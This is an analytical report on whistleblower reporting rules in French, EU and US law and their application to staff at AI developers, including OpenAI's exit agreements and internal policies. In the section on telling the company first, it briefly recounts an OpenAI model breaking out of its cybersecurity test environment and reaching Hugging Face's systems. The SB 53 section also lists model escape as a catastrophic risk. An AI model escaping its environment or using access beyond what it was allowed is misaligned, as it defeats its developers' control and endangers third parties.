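When the law passed, campaigners saw it as an advance because France had no general protection for whistleblowers. Transparency France (2017), an anti-corruption group that coordinated the campaign, called the law's definition of a whistleblower the most open in the world. The group traced the three steps to a 1998 British law and to rulings of the European Court of Human Rights.

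The definition covered serious threats to the public interest as well as crimes and serious breaches of the law, so, like New York's amended law, it could protect an employee who reported a dangerous AI model even if the developer had broken no rule. It excluded national defence secrets, medical secrets and communications between lawyers and clients, according to the text reproduced by CDG 09 (2024), which manages local government staff in the south of France.

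The law firm CMS's *Protection des lanceurs d'alerte* sets out the order in which an employee had to report. The employee first went to a direct or indirect supervisor, the employer, or someone the employer had designated. If that person did not check within a reasonable time whether the report was admissible, the employee could go to the judicial authorities, an administrative authority or a professional body. If whichever of these received the report did not deal with it within three months, the employee could make it public. If there was grave and imminent danger or a risk of irreversible damage, the employee could skip the employer and also go public.

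The law did not define a reasonable time. Suppose a researcher told her manager on March 1 that a model was unsafe and heard nothing. If two months was a reasonable time, she could go to an authority on May 1 and to a newspaper on August 1. But a court could later decide that two months was too short and that she had gone to the authority too early.

The wording also caused difficulty because it let an employee move to the next step if the employer failed to check whether her report was admissible, rather than if the employer failed to fix the problem. If a manager replied within a week that the report was admissible and then did nothing, she could not be sure that the law let her go further. Guidance for public employees from the French defence ministry, the Ministère des Armées, was looser and let them go to an authority if the recipient took no action. It also listed unions and campaign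 groups alongside the media as ways of making a report public, so an employee who wanted a union to publicise a problem had to wait until the last step.

### Losing protection over the order

An employee who took the steps out of order risked losing whistleblower status, according to a note on the law from Ucanss, the employers' federation for France's social security funds. This was true even if the report had merit. An engineer who wrote to her manager and a regulator on the same morning would have contacted the right people, but she would not have given the manager a reasonable time to respond. The French rule resembled proper exhaustion in this respect, although it did not require employees to file within a few days or use particular forms.

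The required order of reporting was hardest on employees who had reason to distrust their managers. Sapin II lacked New York's exceptions for concealment and for supervisors who already know of the problem and will not act. Unless the danger was grave and imminent, an employee who expected to be fired for reporting had to report first to the people who could fire her.

Few people sought official help under this system. The Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles complaints about public services, discrimination and the police, also advises and protects whistleblowers. In 2021 it received 89 complaints from whistleblowers, compared with more than 72,000 about public services (Défenseur des droits, 2024). The number may be low because the law deterred people from reporting, because few employees had heard of it, or because workplaces resolved most concerns internally, and the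 count alone is not enough to tell which.

### From a fixed order to a choice

Under the European Commission's proposal for a directive, published in April 2018, employees generally had to report internally first. They could go straight to an authority only in certain cases, such as when the company had no internal channel or when telling the company could jeopardise an official investigation. Most national governments, including France's, wanted to keep that order. The European Parliament and whistleblower organisations wanted employees to be able to choose where to report first.

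The two sides made much the same arguments the SEC had heard eight years earlier. In March 2019 the negotiators agreed to let employees choose.

The result was the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). Article 10 lets people report to an authority after reporting internally, or "by directly reporting through external reporting channels". Article 7 requires governments to encourage internal reporting first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and "where the reporting person considers that there is no risk of retaliation". The employee judges the risk of retaliation, and she keeps her protection even if a court would have judged it differently. Under New York's law, an employee who skips the supervisor must convince a court that one of the exceptions applied.

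The directive still makes public disclosure the last step in most cases. In those cases, Article 15 protects a person who goes to the press or posts information online only if she first reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer, and no appropriate action followed in time. A report to the employer alone is not enough, even if the employer ignores it. The Right to Warn letter from AI company staff proposed a similar order for public disclosure.

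Article 15 also allows a person to disclose a breach publicly straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe that it may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

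| | Sapin II (2016) | The directive (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Before telling an authority | Tell the employer and allow a reasonable time | No condition |
| Before telling the public | Allow the authority three months | Allow the authority three months, or six in justified cases |
| Exception for danger | Grave and imminent danger, or a risk of irreversible damage | Reasonable grounds to believe in an imminent or manifest danger |
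| Exception for fear of retaliation | None | Yes, if reporting to the authority would itself carry the risk |

Employers also have about three months to respond. An employee who reports first to the employer and then to an authority, and waits for both to respond, may have to hold off going public for a little over six months, or nine if the authority has good reason to take longer. That is close to the 230 days the federal prison procedure can take. But the employee can shorten the wait by going straight to the authority, which a prisoner who wants to sue cannot do.

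The directive's wording on danger would probably help AI staff more than New York's does. A researcher worried about a release six months away could argue that the danger is manifest even if it is not imminent, and she needs only reasonable grounds for believing so. The directive also answers part of LawAI's worry about publishing dangerous capabilities, because it shields people from liability for disclosing information only if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A researcher could justify telling a newspaper that a model helps people make biological weapons, but she would struggle to defend publishing the instructions it gives.

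### What employers have to provide

Companies can no longer insist that workers report to them first, but the European Union directive still requires every company with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must follow up reports, and the channel must keep the reporter's identity confidential. The company must also give staff clear information about how to report to the authorities instead.

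Other provisions make it harder to punish people who use either route. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. No contract or company policy can waive her rights, so a nondisclosure agreement cannot restore the mandatory ladder. The protections also cover contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees, job applicants and former staff. Section 740 probably leaves out some of these people, including unpaid testers.

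The directive also provides penalties for people who knowingly report false information. This deals with malicious reports directly, without making honest employees wait.

### France after 2022

Governments had until December 17, 2021 to bring their laws into line with the directive. France passed its reform on March 21, 2022, and it took effect that September. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had earlier passed a bill that followed the directive closely. The bill let a whistleblower report to an authority directly or after using the internal channel, and the final law kept that choice.

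The Paris law firm Vigo Avocats (2022) explained that the reform also extended protection to the whistleblower's relatives and colleagues, and to unions and associations that help. The text of the law, published by the legal news service Dalloz Actualité (2022), requires organisations with at least 50 staff to set up an internal procedure after consulting staff representatives. Staff in organisations without such a procedure can report internally to a supervisor. The directive covers breaches of European law in listed fields, but France also gave employees the same choice for purely national matters, which the directive did not require.

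Complaints to the Defender of Rights rose from 89 in 2021 to 134 in 2022 and 306 in 2023. Modern Ghana, a news site, reports 519 in 2024 and more than 900 in 2025, about ten times the figure from before the reform. The Defender attributes the rise partly to greater public awareness of the law. Cleo Bour of the Maison des lanceurs d'alerte, which gives whistleblowers legal and psychological help, told the site that unions, lawyers and courts now know the system better.

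These figures count people who asked the Defender for advice or protection, including protection from retaliation. They do not count reports of wrongdoing or show how many people had told their employer first. A rise could mean that more people dare to report, more employers retaliate, or more victims of retaliation know where to go. The choice of channel also took effect at the same time as several other changes.

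Whistleblowers still faced personal hardship after the reform. Whistleblowing Monitor's *New Report from Defender of Rights Finds Whistleblower Protections Still Inadequate*, a summary of the Defender's findings for 2022 and 2023, describes gaps in public awareness and support that leave whistleblowers vulnerable. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) still called for better psychological and financial support. The directive requires governments to provide free advice but leaves financial and psychological support optional. An employee who can now go straight to a regulator may still spend months without a salary while a court decides whether her employer retaliated.

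Employers had feared that staff would stop using internal channels if they could go elsewhere. The evidence on this is thin, partly because the yearly statistics that governments send the Commission under the directive cover reports to authorities but not reports inside companies. The nearest figures come from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems. Its *2026 Benchmark du lancement et de la gestion des alertes* (2026) puts the median at a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, up from 1.57 in each of the two previous years. These figures are not specific to France, and companies that buy such a system may encourage reporting more than others do. They give no sign of a collapse in internal reporting, but they cannot show what effect the French reform had on it.

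### Reports under the EU AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the same directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The article has been in force since August 2, 2026. An employee of an AI developer in the EU can therefore report a suspected infringement to an authority without telling the company, and can sue in a national court if the company punishes her for it.

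The directive already protected some reports about AI, because it covered product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. A researcher who reported in 2025 that a chatbot leaked personal data could have relied on it, but one who reported that a developer had skipped a risk assessment required only by the AI Act probably could not.

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before the August date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27. The regulation did not change Article 87 or its starting date, but it postponed most duties concerning high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. These include certain AI tools for hiring and certain safety components in products. A company that ignores a duty before it applies has not yet broken the law, so an employee who reports the company may have no infringement to point to.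 The directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", which might help if the deadline is close.

The regulation did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. It also created a new type of violation for employees to report. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

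The directive gives weaker protection to employees who report a danger that breaks no rule. It covers unlawful acts and acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, so a researcher might argue that a developer had followed the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. If the Act does not address the danger, she would have to rely on national law. French law still protects reports of threats to the public interest, and since the 2022 reform the threat no longer has to be serious.

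### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its own reporting channel at the end of November 2025. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow a report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

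The tool opened about eight months before Article 87 took effect. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that early users would be exposed to retaliation until then, and that the Commission acknowledged the gap and pointed to the tool's encryption. Anonymity was therefore the main protection for people whose reports fell outside the fields the directive already covered.

Confidentiality still matters now that legal protection exists, because a lawsuit can take years. The employee does not have to speak to a manager first, so the company does not get the clue to her identity that it can get under New York's notice rule. It may still guess who she is if few people had access to the information. The directive forbids authorities to reveal information from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity, except when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court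 proceeding.

Ganz and Koch warned that a report achieves little if the agency that receives it cannot act. The AI Office has considerable powers, and the 2026 regulation enlarged them for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For most of these systems, the Office can inspect premises in the EU, question staff, order the company to provide access to the system, and impose fines. The regulation also says the Office must have adequate resources, though that depends on the EU's budget.

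Many frontier developers are American, and their staff in the United States benefit much less from all this. The Commission's description of the tool does not limit it to people working in Europe, so a researcher in New York could presumably use it. But the directive protects people through the laws of EU countries, and section 740 lists only American public bodies. If her employer identified and dismissed her, she would probably have no claim under section 740, even if she had told her supervisor first.

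## Laws and proposals for AI staff on whom to tell and in what order

Employees of US AI developers rely mainly on state law for whistleblower protection, although several bills in Congress would add federal protection. California's SB 53 and the main federal bills all let an employee go to the authorities without telling the company first. The case for requiring employees to report internally first still matters, because people who want stronger whistleblower protection accept parts of it and the wording of one bill may have an effect similar to that requirement.

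### The case for telling the company first

The people closest to a fault can usually fix it fastest. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its cybersecurity testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an engineer had noticed the environment's weakness beforehand, a colleague could have paused the test within minutes, while an official would first have had to find out what the test was and who was running it.

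Insiders are also better able to judge whether a worry is right. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, write that often only the people who helped create a model have the knowledge to identify its risks. They offer this as a reason to protect whistleblowers, but it is also a reason to check a worry with colleagues. A researcher who saw one alarming test result may not know that another team has since fixed the problem, and an official who sees only that result is even less likely to know. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey of frontier developers' employees in which every respondent was either "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

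Reports can also leak valuable or dangerous information. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law "might allow disgruntled employees to steal from their former employers with impunity". LawAI adds that developers would have less reason to invest in research if rivals could soon obtain their breakthroughs. Raising a concern only inside the company avoids these risks.

The best reason for a fixed order is that a quick check with colleagues can prevent a false alarm caused by a misunderstanding. But employees can make that check without a law that requires it, and it works only if their colleagues are free to answer honestly. A false alarm in a confidential report takes some of officials' time and leads to an awkward inquiry for the company, but a sound warning that never leaves the company could do far more harm.

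LawAI wants the law to protect confidential reports to the government, as do Bullock and Arnold. Neither concludes that employees should have to tell the company first. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry to the main federal bill, which lets employees choose whether to tell the company first. They also noted that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom they call libertarian-minded, had reacted favourably to the whistleblower protections in California's bill.

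### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on June 4, 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signers complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

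The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, explained what kind of information each principle concerns.

| | What the company would promise | Information concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions |
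| 2 | To provide an anonymous process for telling the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Confidential information |
| 3 | To let staff raise concerns openly, including in public | Confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| 4 | Not to punish staff who publish confidential information after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern |

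In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded to the companies that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before publishing confidential information. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

Saunders wants a concern to go to all the recipients at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest can evaluate it. Because some recipients are outside the company, this is not an internal-first rule. In his example, an anonymous report reaches every member of the board, an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, and a technical expert at another government body. His example of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may want to keep the matter quiet. The regulator would hear of a concern when the company does under Saunders's scheme, whereas an employee may have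 to wait before telling a regulator under New York's notice rule.

Employees would have to wait only before telling the public. In Saunders's example, a company's policy gives it 30 days to explain how it will address a concern. An employee who hears nothing in that time talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible. The EU directive generally gives an authority three months to respond to a report.

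The letter does not define an "adequate" process or explain when one has "failed". Saunders's example is an easy case because the company never replies. If the company had sent a vague promise on the 29th day, the employee would have to decide whether that counted as a failure. Saunders answers that companies should not punish people who publicly claim that the process has failed. He describes the four points as principles rather than laws, and a company that ignores them breaks no rule.

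### What California protects

California enacted some of these ideas in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish a covered employee for reporting that they have broken the Act or that their activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this.

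A covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Gantt, writing on the labour law site OnLabor, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in one of several listed ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

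The law allows the employee to tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It sets no order among them. The list omits the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency to which developers must report safety incidents. An employee who warned that office about a danger, without alleging that the company had broken any law, might not be protected.

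Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. According to the text that Kodama and Chen quote, the company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. The company therefore needs a way to update someone it cannot identify, such as a secure inbox like the European AI Office's.

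SB 53 does not require the employee to use the internal process or wait for an update before calling the attorney general. It also bars a developer from adopting a policy or contract that "prevents" covered employees from making protected reports. A company that ordered its risk staff to finish its internal process before contacting the attorney general would probably break the law.

Other employees in California rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to correct it. SB 53 makes this protection more useful, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A software engineer who reports that her company ignored its own framework is therefore reporting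 a breach of law. In New York, the court in *Cueto* held that company policies did not count as law.

The table shows how the two California laws divide employees of a large frontier developer.

| | Report of a breach of SB 53 | Report of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Report of a smaller danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for safety risks | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
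| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

An employee in the second row has no protection under either law for reporting a danger that breaks no law, even to her own manager. Suppose an engineer who works on training efficiency notices that a model gives excellent advice on making a pathogen. A colleague on the risk team could safely report it, but she might not be able to. Her protection depends on her job rather than on what she noticed, an inequity like the one Justice Stevens saw in prison grievance rules.

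### Late changes to SB 53

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Ganz and Koch point in particular to legislators' last-minute decision to cut protection for outside organisations that test models. If such an organisation finds that a model is dangerous and the developer ignores its warning, a nondisclosure agreement can still stop the organisation from telling a regulator or even the developer's board.

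An earlier version of the bill, which LawAI analysed, covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that the final law covers some contractors, though Gantt cites another critic who thinks it clearly excludes them. Other changes strengthened the bill. The final law lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and it bans restrictive contracts as well as restrictive policies.

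The threshold still excludes serious dangers. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical model that can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage and crippling critical infrastructure. That damage is far below $1 billion, so the attacks would qualify only if they endangered more than 50 people. Gantt's example, chatbots that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes, would probably not qualify either.

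These limits matter more because companies have to disclose little themselves. Ganz and Koch say that a developer must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for a new model, but need not give specifics or update the assessment when it discovers a new risk. In their view, this leaves a small and poorly defined group of employees to report concrete risks from released models.

### The bills in Congress

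Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job and whether or not their employer is a frontier developer. It would let them report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to act, in any order. The bill also covers reports of security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

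Under the bill, no contract or company policy could waive an employee's rights, so a policy of requiring staff to report internally first could not take away their protection. But a company could still have such a policy, and staff who believed it was binding might obey it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) therefore want Congress to add a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

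The legislative trackers congress.wiki and Bill Sponsor showed no action on either version in the year after its introduction. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

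Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft lists almost the same recipients, again in no set order, but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law related to AI. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* likewise describes the protection as covering reports of "a violation of federal AI law".

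The draft's text, Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), may go further than the summary. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, which shield reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court could read this as giving AI staff the same protection, or it could decide that the paragraphs apply only to government employees. An employee who wanted to report a danger that broke no law would not know which reading a court would adopt.

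The answer could matter a great deal in California, because the draft would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. DLA Piper thinks this could override SB 53. General employment laws would survive, including section 1102.5, but that section does not cover reports of dangers that involve no violation of law. New York's general law does cover such reports if the employee has first tried to tell the employer or fits an exception. Illinois also protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers, as LawAI explains.

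Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte, 2026), lists audits, risk frameworks and incident reports but does not mention whistleblowers. The bill went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu has sponsored a broad AI bill with whistleblower protections, which he described as "not designed to be controversial". House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

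### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Unlike the draft read narrowly, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act clearly covers some dangers that break no law. In the definition Gantt quotes, a violation includes a company's "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a serious and specific threat to national security or to public health or safety. The employee therefore has to report the company's poor response as well as the danger.

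Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law uses this language. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to take years to settle what that means. Until then, a company that had fired an employee could argue that almost any step it had taken, such as a meeting or a minor safeguard, was an appropriate response. They call this "a built-in defence", though they allow that the wording may have been "a benign drafting choice".

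The condition could serve a reasonable purpose. Developers test models partly to find dangers. If a company discovers that a model can help make a weapon and decides not to release it, the company has done what the public would want, and it seems odd to call the discovery a violation. But protecting an employee who reports the discovery in confidence would do the company little harm, because the official who received the report could see that the company had dealt with the problem.

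The bill does not require employees to report internally first, but this condition may push them to do so, because a company can hardly fail to respond to a danger it does not know about. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model can plan devastating cyberattacks and tells the Attorney General the next day. If the company fires her, its lawyers can argue that it never had a chance to respond. She would have a stronger case if she had told her manager first and waited, but she would have to guess how long to wait, as she would under New York's notice-and-cure period.

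The bill limits this effect. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company's conduct is a violation. If managers have already seen the test results and approved the release, as in LawAI's hypothetical, she does not need to tell them again. The condition also does not apply to reports of lawbreaking or weak security. It acts as an unstated requirement to report internally first mainly when an employee discovers a new danger that breaks no law, the kind of danger that led the Right to Warn signatories to write their letter.

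The same words could also leave internal reports unprotected. The bill uses one definition of a violation for reports to the authorities and for reports to a supervisor. Under a literal reading, a researcher who tells her manager about a danger an hour after finding it is not yet reporting a failure to respond, so she might have no claim if the manager fired her for it. A court might well reject that reading, but she would have to bring a case to find out. New York's law does not have this problem, because it protects a complaint to a supervisor about the danger itself.

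Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, so that the bill protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that federal law has applied to government employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts applying this standard have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. The change would protect the researcher both if she told her manager on Monday and if she told the Attorney General on Tuesday.

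### Taking a retaliation claim to the Labor Department

Both the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Great American AI Act draft contain an explicit exhaustion requirement, but it applies to retaliation complaints, not to safety reports. An employee fired for reporting must first complain to the Secretary of Labor. She can sue in federal court, with a jury, only if the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days and she did not cause the delay in bad faith.

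This requirement differs from the prison rule because the Labor Department is not the organisation the employee is accusing. It also applies only after she has made her report, so the regulator can act on her warning while she waits for a decision about her job.

That delay could still be serious for someone whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years at a time while a complaint is pending. They also want the Act to allow temporary court orders that keep whistleblowers in their jobs during a case. The bill offers reinstatement and double back pay to those who win, but does not make clear whether back pay includes unvested equity.

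An independent agency can also turn people away for reasons unrelated to the merit of their complaints. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Grassley and another senator who had written the provision protested, and Congress extended its protections to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

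AI evaluators could face a similar problem. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may examine a developer's model under an unpaid partnership, so the developer is not her employer. If the developer retaliates against her for reporting what she found, she may have no claim against it. Gitau and colleagues would extend the Act to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

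### What trade-secret law already allows

Companies' interest in secrecy does not require employees to report internally first, at least when they suspect a violation of the law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity from civil and criminal liability for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking, and the wording LawAI quotes does not require them to tell the company beforehand.

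An engineer who suspects that her company has broken its safety framework would therefore have immunity if she sent internal documents as evidence to California's attorney general, but not if she sent them to a newspaper.

The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. This gap could also weaken the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If a researcher revealed a trade secret while reporting a lawful but dangerous model, the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected by the Act. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger.

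Employees can often report a concern without revealing trade secrets. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. A researcher can tell an official what a model did in a test, and that managers ignored the result, without explaining how to build the model.

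Officials might still leak what they receive. LawAI's idea of protecting only reports to a single government office would reduce that risk, especially if the office already had experience with sensitive information about AI. Employees would have less choice, since they could no longer take the same concern to a member of Congress with full protection, but they could still reach the government without going through the company.

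Neither the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nor the draft Great American AI Act protects disclosure to the press. Ganz and Koch advised against such protection in their drafting guide, but in July 2026 they, Gitau and Sayidali recommended it under certain conditions. Their proposal would protect an employee who went public after she had reported internally or externally and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time. It would also protect her if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment. The proposal excludes classified information. It would put the press last in most cases but, like the Right to Warn letter, would not require an employee to tell the company before the government.

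## How internal channels have worked at AI companies

Like the employees who won SEC awards, AI staff will probably raise most problems at work first, whatever the law requires. How those reports are handled depends on the company. Most of the evidence on this comes from OpenAI, because it has published more about its channels than any other frontier developer and several of its disputes with staff became public.

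### Exit agreements and the need for consent

OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk and forbade anyone who signed to mention that the agreements existed. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes how they became public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, announced his resignation in April 2024 and refused to sign. On May 11 he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

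The news site Vox published an investigation on May 17. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provisions that let the company take equity back. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about and approved the provisions.

OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them. The agreements stayed secret until one person risked a large sum of money to talk about them. The company backed down on equity within a day of the press report. If anyone had objected internally during the previous seven years, the company had kept the terms anyway.

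In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements with its staff. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, an appeal by the law firm that represented anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, lists the main points:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's prior consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
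- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement is harsher than an exhaustion requirement. A prisoner who loses every appeal inside the prison may then sue, but an employee who needs consent has to stay silent for as long as the company refuses it. She also has to tell the company what she wants to report and to whom. If the terms were as the whistleblowers described them, they were hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding reports.

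OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer. The SEC has not made public whether it acted on the complaint. Five senators wrote to Altman that July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any provision that could penalise employees for raising concerns. OpenAI had already promised to release former employees from their non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. By the time of AIWI's account, only five former employees had said publicly that OpenAI had released them.

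Kokotajlo has since asked for a less drastic option than "quitting your job and going public", as quoted by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. He wants employees to be able to keep their jobs while quietly showing regulators what they are seeing.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published its three-page policy on raising concerns that October. It replaced the policy with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. The table compares the two versions (OpenAI 2024; OpenAI 2026).

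| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line | The same for misconduct, plus Compliance and some other teams; Compliance or the Integrity Line for safety concerns that need more attention |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, and the company can exchange messages with the sender |
| Deadlines | None | For misconduct, an acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days; none for safety concerns |
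| Appeal | None described | None described |
| Reports to authorities | Not prohibited | Expressly allowed, without telling OpenAI first |

The last row is the most relevant to internal-first rules. OpenAI's 2026 policy strongly encourages staff to use internal channels, but lets them go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress without notifying the company, and promises them protection from retaliation if they do so in good faith. It also points them to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic dangers. OpenAI allegedly once required staff to get its consent before going to the authorities, but on paper it now requires no prior step.

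OpenAI still tells contractors and agency workers to report misconduct to their own employer first if it involves no OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. This instruction does not stop them from going to the authorities.

The new policy also changed how the company treats safety concerns when no one has broken a rule. In 2024, an AI safety concern counted as possible misconduct only if someone had violated a law or a company policy. Any other worry about a product launch was a "business or policy" concern, which the company referred to the team already responsible for the subject. An engineer's complaint that a launch was unsafe could therefore go to the people planning it. The 2026 policy creates a separate category for safety concerns, with examples such as weak safeguards and gaps in testing.

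But for these concerns, Compliance checks only whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. Suppose a researcher thinks a model's safeguards are too weak. If Compliance finds that the responsible managers have seen her test results and decided to go ahead, it can close the matter without anyone new judging whether they were right. It can also pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy states that the process is not a formal investigation.

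This design is defensible because compliance staff are rarely experts on model safety, and a company cannot reopen every launch because one employee disagrees. The process would help a researcher whose results had never reached the people in charge. It does much less for one whose managers have read the results and don't care, because she needs someone outside the chain of command.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy and judged that the company had fully or partly met eight of them. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance because the legal team, which was heavily involved in the old process, has a duty to protect the company.

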